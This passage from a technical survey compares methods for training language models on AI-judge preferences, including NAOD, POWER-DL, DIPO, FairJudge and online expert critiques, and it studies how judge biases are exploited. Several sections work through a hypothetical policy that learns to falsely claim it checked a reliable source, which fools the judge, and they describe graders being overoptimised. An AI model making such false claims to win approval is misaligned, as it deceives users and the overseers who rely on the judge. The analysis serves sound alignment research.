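where $C_P$ is the cost of errors in $W$, which also depends on the chosen pairs. In simulations, NAOD did worse than a rule that ignored the overlap when $m$ was half of $n$ or less, about the same when they were equal, and better when $m$ was twice $n$. Leaving the judge's bias out of the model altogether was far more harmful, with a loss about 40 times that of the correct model.

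Du and colleagues also tested NAOD on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. It reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by 29.1% compared with the rule that ignores the overlap. Accuracy in predicting human votes was nearly the same for NAOD (58.27%), that rule (58.21%) and choosing pairs at random (58.22%). These label counts exclude the 8,575 comparisons, labelled by both people and judges, that were used to learn $X$ and $W$. They calculated the policies from the learned rewards and didn't train a language model, so the benefit for DPO is untested.

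### A loss that distrusts sparse data

Some methods change only the loss and need no human labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, address errors that arise when a dataset rarely compares some answers. A bad answer whose true reward is 1 below a good one's still wins 27% of their comparisons, and DPO treats a single chance win as certain proof that the answer is better. A good answer can also lose by chance, which can lead the policy to abandon it. They construct a case with three answers in which DPO, IPO and several related methods learn a clearly inferior policy at least 10% of the time, however large the dataset.

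Their method, POWER-DL, has two parts. The first replaces DPO's loss on a pair with

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}+\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

This uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model. The last term, with strength $\eta$, trains the policy to imitate chosen answers, which keeps it close to text that the data cover well.

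The second part, dynamic labels, lets each label change during training. At every step, the label moves a fraction of the way towards the value at which its pair would stop affecting the policy. The policy learns slowly from comparisons that are rare in the data, so their labels approach that value before it has learned much, and it keeps roughly its original preference. It learns from common comparisons before their labels have moved far.

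Llama-3-8B trained with POWER-DL on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 had a length-controlled win rate of 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.5% for DPO. Of the 13.0-point gain, eleven points came from the new loss and two from dynamic labels. In three other settings, the gain over DPO was 4.5 to 6.3 points. POWER-DL also maintained or improved the models' scores on maths and other tests that don't need a judge.

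None of this removes a bias that affects all the labels. Rashidinejad and Tian assume that every label comes from the true reward through a Bradley-Terry model. When a judge supplies the labels, the "true reward" in their theorem is the judge's score. If the judge favours long answers 70% of the time, ten comparisons might show five or nine wins for length, and POWER-DL guards against such chance variation. Ten thousand comparisons will show about 7,000 wins, and dynamic labels rely most on frequent comparisons. People who valued length would produce the same data, so no method that uses only these labels can tell a bias from a preference. Dividing by length restrains long answers, but only because the developers chose that weight, as with the length penalties described earlier.

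### When the policy writes something new

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains a false claim that it was checked against a reliable source. The judge always prefers an answer with this claim, while people who investigate the claim always reject the answer. After some training, 20% of the policy's answers contain the claim.

The 200 human-labelled pairs contain 400 answers, and there is a 96% chance that none makes the claim. If none does, DDPO has no disagreement to learn from. Even if one does, DDPO's weights adjust only for differences between the two original datasets, not for how the policy has changed since.

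DIPO does follow the policy, by weighting each human-labelled answer by how much more likely the policy has become to write it. For an answer that uses the trick, that weight is $0.2/0.0001 = 2{,}000$. The trick now makes the judge overstate the policy's win rate by 20 points. But 96% of the time, none of the 400 labelled answers uses the trick, and DIPO estimates this error as zero. If one does, the estimate is about 500 points. The estimate is right on average over many datasets, but a developer has only one. DIPO clips extreme weights to keep training stable, and a cap of 10 would turn the 500 points into 2.5, which is far too small. Labelling more old answers improves the estimate very slowly.

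NAOD would need a feature in $W$ for false claims of checking, and earlier comparisons are unlikely to have revealed that feature. POWER-DL doesn't detect these claims either, but it may delay them by keeping the policy near the chosen answers in the data. Its guarantee compares the policy only with other policies that the data cover well. In online training, the data would soon cover answers with the false claim well, and the judge would always label those answers as chosen.

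### Retraining the judge

Developers can also remove known biases from the judge before using it. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on pairs altered in order, length, format, reasoning style or the model that wrote them, so that the verdicts would not depend on these features. It also rewarded consistency between scores and direct comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels 76.8% of the time, up from 69.6% for its base model. Without the DPO stage that targets biases, agreement was still 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. The false claim of checking would probably still fool this judge, because the alterations did not include it.

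The remaining option is to keep collecting labels on the policy's current outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* does this with a cheap grader and an expensive expert. The policy trains against the grader, then the expert critiques the policy's latest answers, and the grader learns from those critiques before training resumes. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. The other setting was the research-plan task described earlier, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

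The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered, and how many times fewer expert-graded answers it used.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, stopped at the best checkpoint | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions based on the critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
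| Fine-tuned on the critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the grader's instructions worked once at most. After the policy had trained against a grader for 350 steps, new instructions generally couldn't restore the grader's original agreement with the expert. Fine-tuning worked if the grader learned from the written critiques. A grader trained only on the expert's scores agreed with the expert again after each update, but it was overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. The critiques may teach the grader why an answer is bad, which carries over better to answers it hasn't seen.

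The study also tested having the expert critique the answers on which it and the grader disagreed most. This improved the grading instructions no more than choosing answers at random did.

These policies were trained with GRPO, but iterative DPO could follow the same schedule by updating the judge before each round of labelling. The false claim would then appear in 20% of the new answers, so an expert who checked sources would see it about 20 times in a sample of 100. The update has to come early because the researchers found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

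But the expert in both settings was itself an AI judge, Claude Opus. Recovering 100% means that the policy scored as high with Opus as a policy trained directly on Opus's scores, and human raters didn't confirm that the stories or plans were better. Direct training eventually made the policy's answers collapse into near-repetitions, so the researchers stopped it by hand and used the score at that point as the maximum. If Opus also accepted the false claim, its critiques would teach the grader to accept it, and the measured recovery would still be 100%.
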